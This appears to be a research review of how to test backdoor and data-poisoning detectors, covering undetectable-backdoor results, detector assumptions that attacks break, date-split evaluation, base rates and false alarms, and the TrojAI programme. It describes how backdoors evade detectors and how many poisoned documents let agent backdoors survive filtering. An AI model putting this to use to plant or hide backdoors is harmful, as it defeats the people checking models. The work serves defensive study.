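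An attacker who trains the model can do more than one who only supplies data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that such an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm detects. The paper's digital-signature method works on any model if the defender can only query the model. Without the attacker's secret key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. For two simple kinds of network, the attacker can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to a defender who has the weights and the training data.

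*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends this second guarantee to pretrained image classifiers with several layers, for an attacker who edits the weights. Three existing detectors did little better than chance. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean copy with random noise added. A detector could therefore reject every model with that noise, but it would also reject harmless ones. Neither result covers attackers who only poison data. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

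### Detection under a stated assumption

These hidden backdoors defeat a defender who has only the model. A run-time detector also receives the triggered input, and Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse that case as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the detector, chooses a clean function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
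3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f at x* but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The detector receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

The detector can predict the function's answer at the given input from its answers at other random inputs. It repeats this several times and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual answer. How well this works depends on how flexible the functions are. The measure is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. The best guaranteed chance of winning is

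max(½, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million, the chance of failure is on the order of 0.0001. This guarantee covers adaptive attacks, since the attacker knows the detector, but it sets no limit on computing time. With a realistic limit, detection is still possible for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. Under cryptographic assumptions, it is impossible for the very broad class of functions that circuits of moderate size can compute.

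The guarantee also depends on the trigger being random. For example, suppose each function outputs 1 for exactly one input and 0 for all others. If the attacker knew the trigger x* before choosing the clean function f, f could output 1 at x* and the backdoored function could output 1 at some other random input. The backdoored function with its trigger would then look just like a clean function with a random input, and the detector could only guess. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so a defender who relies on this result needs a reason to think the trigger is as good as random.

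For poisoned training data, Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the given label on examples with a certain feature, when k training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding one more picture of a rare dog breed to the training set helps a model recognise that breed, while adding one more picture containing grass changes little. A successful backdoor raises g from a low value with no poison to a high value with all the poison included, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. Any feature stronger than the backdoor's trigger would make a better trigger.

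The poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem if the trigger is stronger, by a large enough margin, than every other feature with equally many examples, and if a linear formula predicts the effect of each training example accurately enough. Solving the problem exactly takes too long, so Khaddaj and colleagues used an approximate search. They trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attack settings, and the search achieved a ROC-AUC between 0.74 and 0.96. In one setting, removing the 10% of the data with the highest scores and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from 19.9% to 85.1%, while using Activation Clustering instead left it at 19.7%.

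In another setting, with a poison rate of 5%, the assumption at first failed. Each model trained on a random half of the data, which already contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training each model on 30% of the data fixed the problem. But the researchers diagnosed it by looking at the examples they knew to be poisoned. A defender facing a future attack wouldn't know which examples were poisoned and might not notice that the assumption had failed.

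Other detectors depend on assumptions that attackers can break, or already have. The first three rows below follow Khaddaj and colleagues' review.

| Assumption | Attack that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the model | An adaptive attack that makes the groups overlap |
| The trigger has a simple structure, such as a small size | A hat, or another natural-looking object |
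| Poisoned examples do not help the model on clean data | Some clean-label attacks |
| Each image has one label | A scene-level attack on a model that labels many objects per image |

Many detectors built for image classifiers implicitly made the last assumption. Object detection models locate and label every object in a picture, and a scene-level attack can make a model miss objects, mislabel them or report nonexistent ones throughout the picture. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that none of the existing methods it tested, including one adapted to object detection, worked well against such attacks.

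A claim about a detector should state what it assumes about the attack, alongside the detector's error rates. ConfGuard's claim might assume that the attacker trains the model to produce one fixed sentence of more than ten tokens, often enough for the model to memorise it. Testers can then report separate scores for attacks that satisfy the assumption and attacks that break it. Defenders can check whether each newly published attack breaks the assumption before anyone uses the attack on them.

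## Splitting attacks by date

Malware researchers can run a time split because every file comes with some kind of date. To do the same for poisoning detectors, a tester needs a catalogue of dated attacks. The detector's builders may use attacks from before a cutoff date, and the tester uses the later ones to test it. No published study appears to have tested poisoning detectors this way.

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) has the title closest to this topic, but it dates the training examples, not the attacks. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is closer in substance. It tested 16 defences against 12 attacks, and two of the oldest defences, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, did poorly on all four datasets. Both defences date from 2018, and most of the attacks are newer. But the benchmark doesn't score older and newer attacks separately,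 so the two defences may simply be weak.

Researchers who detect AI-generated images have gone further, because new image generators appear all the time. In *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on the generators available up to a given point and tested them on the ones released next. Researchers testing poisoning detectors can copy much of this procedure.

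### How old the usual test attacks are

In the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed, the two most common test attacks were BadNets and Blended, which lays a faint second image over the whole picture. Both date from 2017. The survey lists SIG as the newest of the five most common attacks and dates it to 2021, but cites an unrelated paper on finding backdoors in a network's weights. Barni, Kallas and Tondi introduced SIG in February 2019, in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*. The usual test attacks are therefore at least as old as the survey reports, and probably older.

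The test data are old and simple too. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. The survey's introduction describes them as tested "on" these datasets, but its conclusion has "only on", which would be a much stronger finding. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs. Researchers considered an adaptive attacker for 58% of the defences overall, with rates of about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences.

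Recent work on language models also relies on older attacks. *SpecGuard* (September 2026), a detector of triggered inputs, was tested on four backdoors. The oldest descends from BadNets, and the newest, Sleeper Agent, dates from January 2024. Testers may choose older attacks partly because they are easy to download. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) observes that most public collections of backdoors hardly change after release, so a defence tuned to them can look robust but fail against attacks they never included.

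### Building the catalogue

A tester can start from existing lists. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, includes timelines of attacks and defences, and BackdoorBench describes 16 attacks in a common format. Each date still needs checking against the original paper. For example, Abad and colleagues' table of test attacks dates AdvDoor to 2022, but their reference list dates it to 2021.

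The catalogue should also identify each attack by its original paper, because different attacks can share a name. The Sleeper Agent in SpecGuard's tests is a language-model backdoor that depends on context, such as the date, while the one Wu and colleagues cite is a clean-label attack on image classifiers.

An attack is dated by its earliest public description, because a future attack is one first made public after the cutoff date. Narcissus, a clean-label image attack, appeared as a preprint in April 2022 and at a conference in November 2023. Using the conference date would make it a future attack for a detector frozen at the end of 2022, even though the detector's builders had eight months to read the preprint. The other dates are still worth recording. The code release date shows when the attack became easy to run, and the date of first known use shows when defenders needed protection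 from it.

Wu and colleagues group attacks by properties such as whether the trigger is visible, whether it covers the whole image and whether the attacker changes the labels. SIG adds faint sine-wave stripes to the whole image and keeps the correct labels. Blended uses the same general type of trigger but changes the labels. Similarly, BadNets and the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues both use a visible patch, but only BadNets changes the labels.

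Whether such a pair counts as one family or two depends on the detector. The difference in labels decides the question for a filter that looks for wrong labels, while the type of trigger matters more for a detector that reconstructs triggers from a finished model. The tester should settle the grouping before seeing any results, because a tester who has seen them may be tempted to count every missed attack as a new family, or every detected attack as one.

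Which attacks belong in the test also depends on what the detector's developers claim it can stop. Wu and colleagues class WaNet as an attack that requires control of the training process. If the developers of a training-data filter claim only that it stops attackers who supply data, its failure to detect WaNet in its original form does not refute their claim.

**Late variants of early families.** A new paper may describe an old attack with small changes, and catching that attack is little evidence that a detector will catch new kinds. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) measured the difference for three network intrusion detectors. When trained on the earliest 70% of the traffic from each attack family and tested on the latest 30%, the detectors caught between 96.2% and 99.8% of the attacks. When the researchers kept the time split but left one attack out of training,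 the detectors' average detection rates for the missing attack were 70%, 37% and 18%. Late variants should therefore be scored separately from new families.

### How dates mislead

Windows programs contain a timestamp that is supposed to show when the developer compiled them. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) compared this timestamp with the date VirusTotal first received the file, for nearly 2.9 million programs from the malware dataset EMBER2024. The median gap was 204 days for clean programs and 3,157 days, or more than eight years, for malicious ones. Some programs had timestamps later than the date VirusTotal received them.

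Raff and Kapoor then wrote a strict rule to flag obviously bad timestamps, such as zeros, dates before 1995 and exact values shared by at least 1,000 files. It flagged 24% of clean programs and 45% of malicious ones in the training data. Malware authors falsify timestamps, but clean programs can also have false ones. Some build tools, for instance, insert a fixed value so that the same code always produces an identical file.

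Sorting the test files by timestamp put a random pair in the right order 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The task was hard because the files had all arrived within about twelve weeks of one another. The best machine learning model's estimate of when VirusTotal first received a file was still off by 149 days on average, in a dataset that spans about fifteen months.

VirusTotal's date is more reliable, but it only shows that the file existed by then. Raff and Kapoor, who work at the security company CrowdStrike, know of files that existed for months or years without reaching any such service. A poisoning attack's publication date has the same weakness, because someone may have used the attack long before. The detector's builders may also have heard of it from colleagues or reviewed the paper. A tester should ask the builders which later attacks they already knew about and report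 the answer.

### Freezing the detector and everything in it

The builders have to freeze the choice of checkpoint (the saved version of a network from a particular point in training) along with the design, settings and threshold. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) treats choosing a checkpoint or threshold on the test period as data snooping, and raises the same objection to thresholds computed from the scores of the whole test set. For poisoning, whether that second practice is fair depends on what the detector inspects. A filter for training data has access to the whole dataset in real use, so it can fairly rank all the examples and flag the top few. A run-time detector can't do this because it receives inputs one at a time.

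Suppose a team designs a detector in 2026, trains it only on attacks from before 2019 and tests it on later ones. The designers have still read about the later attacks and may have chosen features that happen to work well against them. A better test on past attacks uses a detector published in 2018, with its original code and settings. The best test is to freeze a detector today and wait for new attacks, but that takes years.

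**Pretrained components.** Many detectors contain a large model that somebody else trained. VDC, for example, uses a language model to help check whether an image matches its label. If such a model's training data include papers about an attack, the detector may benefit from knowledge that nobody had at the split's cutoff date. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes this problem using the as-of date t₀, which is the last day whose information a genuine forecast may use, and the model's training cutoff T. Information can leak whenever T is later than t₀.

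*DatedGPT* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect in finance. It trained a separate language model from scratch for each cutoff year and used each one to predict stock returns from the next year's headlines. Using the latest model for all the old headlines instead raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 3.20 to 3.65. In a second family of models, the ratio rose by 0.15 for one version and 0.60 for another, and a third family showed no such pattern. Nobody appears to have measured the effect for poisoning detectors.

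The developer's stated training cutoff is not always reliable. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model with a cutoff of 1930 that correctly identified the US president in 1936. A tester can check the cutoff by measuring how well the model predicts text from successive years. For a DatedGPT model with a cutoff of 2020, the prediction error rose steadily on text from after that year. The tester can also ask a language model about the later attacks, although a failure to answer doesn't prove that it never read about them.

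*AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of AI-generated images ordered by release date, shows how easily this leak can occur. It lets detectors build on any general-purpose pretrained model. One of its baselines uses DINOv2, an image model from 2023, even when tested on generators from 2018. DINOv2 was not trained on the detection task, but its training data may include images from later generators.

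**Clean data and base models.** The clean items should come from the same period as the attacks, as the second of the malware researchers' three constraints requires. AI-GenBench breaks this rule as well. Its generated images come from models released between 2017 and 2024, but its real photographs come from four collections, none newer than 2021. With poisoned models, it would be a similar mistake to plant old attacks in old networks and new attacks in new ones, because a detector might then respond to the age of the network.

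The remedy is to plant some of the known attacks in the newer networks too. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for detecting generated images, includes five generators in its training, validation and test sets so that researchers can compare known and unknown generators within one test. If a detector does worse on both known and future attacks in the newer networks, the networks are probably the cause. If it does worse only on the future attacks, their novelty is more likely the cause.

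The tester should also measure false alarms on later clean data. The three intrusion detectors had thresholds set to flag 1% of normal traffic, but they flagged between 1.4% and 1.6% of later normal traffic.

### Two cutoff dates, worked through

The table splits nine real attacks at two cutoff dates, 30 June 2018 and 31 December 2022, for a detector that finds backdoored image classifiers by looking for the trigger. "Build" means the builders may use the attack. The dates are from preprints, except AdvDoor's, which is from a conference. The last attack is the one by Choudhary and colleagues that comes with a proof of undetectability.

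| Attack | How it works | Date | Cutoff June 2018 | Cutoff December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Visible patch, wrong labels | August 2017 | Build | Build |
| Blended | Faint overlay, wrong labels | December 2017 | Build | Build |
| SIG | Faint stripes, correct labels | February 2019 | Test, late variant | Build |
| Label-consistent | Visible patch, correct labels | December 2019 | Test, late variant | Build |
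| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | February 2021 | Test, new | Build |
| AdvDoor | Noise computed to fool a model | July 2021 | Test, new | Build |
| Narcissus | Computed noise, correct labels | April 2022 | Test, new | Build |
| Grond | Faint trigger, small changes to weights | January 2025 | Test, new | Test, new |
| Weight edit | Attacker alters the finished model | 2026 | Test, new | Test, new |

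With the earlier cutoff, the builders have two attacks and the tester has seven. Suppose the detector catches both late variants and two of the five new attacks. Its overall score is four out of seven, but the useful result is two out of five, because the late variants use triggers of a type the builders already had. Before scoring, the tester should confirm that each backdoor works in the chosen network and leave out any that doesn't.

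The later cutoff leaves only two attacks for the test. Dating Narcissus by its conference would add a third, making the test half again as large. Avoiding detection is a central aim of the two remaining attacks. According to Abad and colleagues, Grond is hard to spot in the image, in the model's internal features and in its weights. A detector that missed both attacks might still do well against attacks that are less carefully hidden.

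### Too few attacks for a precise score

Even a much larger catalogue leaves wide margins of error. Suppose a detector catches 19 of 20 early families and 10 of 12 later ones. These detection rates, 95% and 83%, are compatible with a large decline or with none. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 75% to 100% for the early families and about 52% to 98% for the later ones. If the three misses had fallen at random among the 32 families, at least two would have landed among the later 12 about 31% of the time.

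Testing more images per family does not help much, because a thousand WaNet images still count as one family. Even a detector that caught every later family would have to be tested on 36 of them before the lower end of its confidence interval passed 90%. BackdoorBench contains 16 attacks, including the older ones.

Results can also depend on the choice of cutoff date, as Chow and colleagues found for malware. AI-GenBench therefore uses several cutoffs. Pellegrini and colleagues divided 36 generators into nine successive groups of four, trained each detector on all the groups up to a given point and tested it on the next group. Performance fell most when the next group contained the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a much more capable type of generator, and fell less sharply when its immediate forerunners appeared. Testing at only one of these points would have given an unusually pessimistic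 result, while testing only later could have missed the drops.

Several cutoffs can also separate detectors that look equal overall. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) presents a detector called FOX and compares it with four others. The researchers had used an image collection called Chameleon to choose their checkpoints. Its creators described it in June 2024 but released it only in December, so the team reported results for generators newer than each date. The scores are mean ROC-AUC:

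| Detector | All 33 generators | 21 from after June 2024 | 14 from after December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOX | 0.961 | 0.948 | 0.934 |
| B-Free | 0.916 | 0.905 | 0.888 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.915 | 0.880 | 0.856 |
| RINE | 0.856 | 0.860 | 0.837 |
| SPAI | 0.822 | 0.827 | 0.825 |

B-Free and DINO-MAC are tied across all the generators, but B-Free leads by 0.032 on the newest 14. SPAI has the lowest scores, and they hardly change. The 21 generators include the newest 14, so the last two columns are not independent tests.

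A tester could set a cutoff at the end of each year, rebuild the detector with the same recipe, and test it on the following year's attacks. Each attack family counts once, in the year it appeared. Rebuilding every year measures how well the recipe works on new attacks, whereas testing one frozen detector on all the later years measures how fast it goes out of date. With only a few new families a year, the yearly scores will vary a lot, so the tester should report the numbers caught and missed along with any average.

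### Published attacks and attacks in use

Unlike a malware archive, which contains programs released to do harm, a catalogue of poisoning attacks consists mostly of research papers. A paper on a new attack is easier to publish if the attack beats existing defences. Wu and colleagues describe an arms race in which each new attack or defence is soon followed by one that breaks its assumptions. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) similarly observes that three attacks on language models, Hidden Killer, StyleBkd and BITE, are stealthy in the sense that they evade particular detectors. Given enough labelled examples of each attack, a defender in the paper's experiments could reconstruct the attack's hidden rule almost as accurately as the attacker's own model had learned it.

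This selection makes a time split harder on well-known detectors than on obscure ones. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) introduces backdoors that do not act as soon as the trigger appears, and tests them against STRIP. If STRIP misses such an attack, that may be because the attack's designers had STRIP in mind. A little-known detector of the same quality might do better only because nobody has tried to beat it. The catalogue should therefore record which detectors each paper tested its attack against, and the tester should report results for those attack-detector pairs separately.

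Real attackers may behave differently from researchers. They can keep using an old method for as long as it works, and Chow and colleagues found old malware still in circulation. An attacker who wants an easy backdoor may well use a patch or a rare word as the trigger instead of a method from the latest conference paper. A test on new publications would then underestimate how many real attacks a detector stops. It could also overestimate the number, because an attacker with a better method has no reason to publish it.

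Public records of real poisoning cases could show which error is larger, but few exist, and even fewer show when the attacker began. For now, a time split can estimate how well a detector will do against attacks published in the next few years, but not what share of real attacks it will stop.

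## Matching poison rates, base rates and alarm thresholds to real use

After choosing the attacks, a tester must still decide how many clean items to include in the test set. Test sets with too much malware have inflated the measured precision of malware classifiers. Tests of backdoor detectors often use equal numbers of backdoored and clean models, though backdoored models are probably far rarer in real use.

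### Poison rate and base rate

The poison rate describes a single dataset, whereas the base rate is the share of poisoned items among everything the detector will inspect.

Suppose a company downloads 1,000 models, and one has a backdoor that an attacker planted by poisoning 10% of its training data. For a detector of backdoored models, the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and the 10% matters only because it may affect how easy the backdoor is to find. For a filter that inspects training examples, the base rate is 10% in that model's dataset and zero in the other 999. For a run-time detector, the base rate is the share of incoming inputs that contain the trigger, which may be tiny even for the backdoored model.

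### Precision when backdoors are rare

If b is the base rate, then

precision = TPR × b / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

A detector of backdoored models with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% will flag about 950 of 1,000 backdoored models and 50 of 1,000 clean ones, so its precision on those models is 95%. An FPR of 5% is an ordinary setting, and *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) uses it to compare several model scanners. If only 100 of 100,000 models have backdoors, the same detector will flag 95 backdoored models and 4,995 clean ones. Its precision falls to 95/5,090, or about 1.9%, and anyone who investigates the alarms will examine about 53 clean models for every backdoored one.

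Tests commonly use equal numbers of backdoored and clean models. Reese and colleagues describe one TrojAI experiment with ten of each per architecture. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* reports accuracy as the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR, which is equivalent to accuracy on a balanced test set. In several of the paper's settings, one older scanner flagged nothing and had an accuracy of 50%, but its accuracy would have been 99.9% if one model in 1,000 had been backdoored.

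To reach 90% precision at that base rate, a detector that raises 95 correct alarms could raise only about 10.6 false ones among the 99,900 clean models, an FPR of about 1 in 9,500. Running a second detector with the same error rates as the first on the flagged models would raise precision from 1.9% to about 27%, but only if the two make independent mistakes. Their mistakes may not be independent, because some clean models contain natural shortcuts that resemble backdoors and could trigger both detectors.

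### How many clean models the test needs

It takes a very large test to demonstrate so low an FPR. If the true rate is f, the chance that n clean models produce no false alarm is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. To rule out a rate of f or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs that chance to be 5% or less, which requires

n ≈ 3 / f

Showing that a detector's false alarm rate is below 1 in 9,500 requires testing about 28,000 clean models with no false alarms, or about 45,000 with one. In another field, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) reports 336 hours without a false alarm, which shows only that the hourly rate is below about 0.9%.

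In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) ran an unusually large test for this field, fine-tuning a small language model more than 1,500 times and sometimes planting a backdoor that made the model's code send web requests to the wrong host. A script condensed the changes in each model's weights into one page, and a large language model judged from that page whether the model had a backdoor. Before building the test set, Bulut fixed the alarm threshold and required the detector to catch at least 75% of backdoored models with no more than 9 false alarms among 320 clean ones. Nine is the largest number that still puts the false positive rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

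The detector flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, so it met both criteria. Its measured false positive rate (FPR) was 2.2%, with an upper bound of about 4.1%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, though, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. Showing an FPR of 1 in 9,500 would require testing almost 90 times as many clean models.

The tester also has to define what counts as an alarm. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) can rate an item as backdoored, suspicious or clean. It rated four of five backdoored items as backdoored, and the fifth and all 17 clean items as suspicious. If only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, the FPR was 0 out of 17, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. If "suspicious" also counts, the FPR was 100%. The developers had refined the scanner's rule on these same items, and the paper warns that the counts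 do not estimate accuracy in general.

### Choosing a score

ROC-AUC hides the problem of rare backdoors for two reasons. It compares one poisoned item with one clean item at a time, so the base rate doesn't affect it. It also weights every FPR from 0 to 100% equally, although a defender facing rare backdoors can use only a narrow range of low FPRs. A detector that caught nothing at any FPR below 1 in 9,500 would lose only about 0.0001 in ROC-AUC for that failure.

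Of two hypothetical detectors of backdoored models, the first gives 1% of clean models higher scores than every backdoored model, and the other 99% lower scores. Its ROC-AUC is 0.99, but it catches nothing until its FPR reaches 1%, and at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 its precision never exceeds about 9%. The second ranks 90% of backdoored models above every clean one and ranks the rest randomly among the clean models. Its ROC-AUC is only 0.95, but it can catch 90% of backdoored models with no false alarms.

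Something like the first case occurred in malware detection. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. MalConv still had a ROC-AUC of 0.958 when the clean programs came from build tools absent from its training data. But it caught no malware at any tested FPR target of 1% or lower, because it scored 18% of those clean programs above 0.999.

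For a detector of backdoored models, the most useful score is usually the TPR at a fixed, low FPR. Neither rate depends on how many backdoored models the tester included, and readers can use both to calculate precision for their own base rate. Defenders can use precision to estimate how much work the alarms will cause, but it should not be the only target, since a detector could achieve 100% by flagging only its surest case. The tuning method of Pendlebury and colleagues therefore maximises precision while limiting the share of malware missed. When it maximises recall instead, it limits the FPR.

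A defender with a fixed number of staff can also measure recall within an alarm budget, which is a limit on false alarms per day. In Canale's simulated company, a set of signature rules found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1%. A method that combined weak signals found 49% with a limit of ten. A fixed budget becomes stricter as an organisation grows, because the same number of false alarms is a smaller share of the clean activity. For one of Canale's methods, a tenfold increase in people and traffic cut recall within the budget from 62% to 32%.

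### Filtering training data

Investigating a false alarm about a model may take days, while a false alarm about a training document only removes that document from the corpus. Suppose a corpus holds 260 million documents, 2,500 of them poisoned, and a filter has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. It discards 2,250 poisoned documents and about 13 million clean ones. Its precision is below 0.02%, yet a developer with plenty of text might accept the loss, as long as the filter does not remove most of a rare and valuable kind of text.

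What matters more is how much poison remains. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues worked with 250 documents but not with 100, whatever the size of the model. In fine-tuning too, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the ASR. A filter should therefore be judged by the number of poisoned documents it lets through. If an attacker needs n documents to survive a filter with recall r, the number to insert is

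N = n / (1 − r)

The attacker must also get the documents into the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a poisoned comment on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. The table combines that estimate with the 250 documents and gives the inserted poison as a share of the tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model.

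| Filter recall | Documents to insert | Share of training tokens | Web pages to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 250 | 0.00016% | 190,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 0.0016% | 1.9 million |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.016% | 19 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.16% | 190 million |

If a filter has 90% recall, an attacker must insert ten times as many documents to get the same number past it, which automated commenting might make possible. To let only 100 poisoned documents through, a filter needs 96% recall if the attacker inserts 2,500 and 99.96% if the attacker inserts 250,000.

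These figures assume that the filter is equally likely to catch every poisoned document. But a filter with an average recall of 90% over ten attack families could catch everything from nine families and nothing from the tenth. An attacker who used the tenth would need only the original 250 documents, so testers should report recall separately for each family.

The number 250 comes from that simple gibberish backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues tried a harder one in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models from scratch on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that issue commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script. They gave each agent 32 attempts per prompt and counted the attack as a success if any attempt produced a malicious command.

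The final attack success rate (ASR) was zero in all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, and the highest was 1.4% with 2,500. When the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest model's ASR averaged 92.7% with an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger and 10.5% with a rare string of characters.

Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall. That follows for the gibberish backdoor, but their results suggest that a weaker filter could help a lot against the harder backdoor. In one series of runs with the rare string, cutting the poison from about 500,000 documents to 50,000, as a filter with 90% recall would, reduced the ASR from 20.0% to 0.8%. To make up for the filter, the attacker would have to poison about 1% of the corpus. The exact figures are unreliable because the series had only one run at each poison rate, and 2,500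 poisoned documents produced a slightly higher ASR than 50,000.

Backdooring an agent through fine-tuning takes a different number of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on one model, in which no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and success became common from about 1,000. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. A tester should therefore insert a stated number of poisoned documents, run the filter, train a model on what remains and measure the ASR. The number of poisoned documents that survive the filter does not by itself show whether a particular backdoor will work.

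### When nobody knows the base rate

Malware researchers could draw on several estimates of how many Android apps are malicious. No comparable figures appear to exist for backdoored models. One way to estimate a base rate is to run a detector on a real collection and check samples of both the flagged and the unflagged items by hand:

base rate = share flagged × precision + share not flagged × miss rate

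The miss rate here is the share of unflagged items that are bad. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports the figures needed to estimate a base rate for a scanner that looks for security flaws in the servers through which AI models use outside tools. About 56% of the sampled findings were real, and 2 of 120 unflagged files contained a real flaw. If such a scanner flagged 3% of files, the estimated base rate would be 3% × 0.56 + 97% × 0.017, or 3.3%. Almost half of that comes from files the scanner missed. Given the uncertainty in the miss rate alone, the base rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%.

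The method is harder to use on backdoored models, because an inspector who does not know the trigger may pass one as clean, which would make the estimate too low. Until better figures exist, testers should report precision over a range of base rates. The table does this for the detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, Bulut's detector, and one with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1 in 9,500.

| Base rate | FPR 5% | Bulut's detector | FPR 1 in 9,500 |
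|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 28% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 3.7% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 47% |

Builders should choose a detector's alarm threshold before the test, using separate clean data and the number of false alarms the defender can handle. If they tune it on a mixture of clean and backdoored items instead, the result depends on the proportion of each. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) chose thresholds that maximised F1 on a separate set of 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. Flagging every model in that set would give an F1 of 0.92, so false alarms had little influence on the choice.

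### Thresholds that drift

A detector whose threshold is fixed in advance may later exceed its target FPR. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of Windows programs, set its threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, and tested it on each of the following eleven months. ROC-AUC never fell below 0.9986, but the actual FPR was 0.35% in January 2020 and 0.62% in February, before returning to 0.1% or less in the later months that Canale lists. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and February's TPR of 98.6%, the rise from 0.1% to 0.62% would cut precision from about 50% to 14%.

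ROC-AUC barely changed because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by the same amount, the order stays the same but more clean programs cross the threshold. Retraining every month helped only partly. The FPR was still 0.34% in January. In February it fell to 0.03%, but the TPR dropped to 95.9%.

Detectors of backdoored models have a similar weakness when the models change. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* found that the fixed thresholds of three earlier detectors, including Neural Cleanse, were no longer optimal for new combinations of architecture and dataset. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared the weight changes in a suspect model with those in clean fine-tuned models. The method flagged two of six clean models trained with a different recipe from the reference models. Rescaling the weight changes to a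 common size removed both false alarms and still caught every backdoor, but zero alarms among six clean models are compatible with a true FPR of up to 39%.

A tester should therefore report the FPR separately for each period and each type of model, with the threshold unchanged, because an average can hide a bad month. Canale also set thresholds on one group of simulated companies and tested them on seven others, aiming for no more than ten false alarms a day. The best methods averaged between 8.7 and 11.0 a day, but each exceeded ten in two to four of the seven.

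After deployment, the defender can watch for drift without knowing which items are poisoned, because when backdoors are rare, nearly all alarms are false and the share of items flagged is close to the false positive rate. If a detector set for a 0.1% false positive rate starts flagging 0.6% of models, either the clean models have changed or someone has begun distributing many backdoored ones. The defender has to examine some of the flagged models to find out which.

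## How the TrojAI programme tested detectors on secret data

Even if a tester chooses the attacks, the class mix and the threshold well, scores can still be inflated if builders use the same test set too often. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a backdoor detector on the same 100 models, and each version would classify 80% of models correctly in the long run. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best will score about 87%. The team will probably keep that version and report its score, although it is no better than the other 19. A public test set leads to inflated scores sooner, because builders can also study its models one by one.

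The US programme TrojAI tried to prevent this by keeping its test models secret. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started it in 2020. IARPA's stated goal was software that quickly and accurately detects backdoors in models before anyone deploys them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built most of the models and ran the tests.

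### Sealed containers and three sets of models

For each round, the organisers trained models for one kind of task, about half of them with backdoors, and divided them into three sets. They published the training set, with labels, so that the competing teams could build detectors. They kept the test set secret on NIST's server, where a team could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and get a score. They also kept the holdout set secret, and at first used it only on detectors that had done well on the test set, to find out whether repeated submissions had tuned them to that set.

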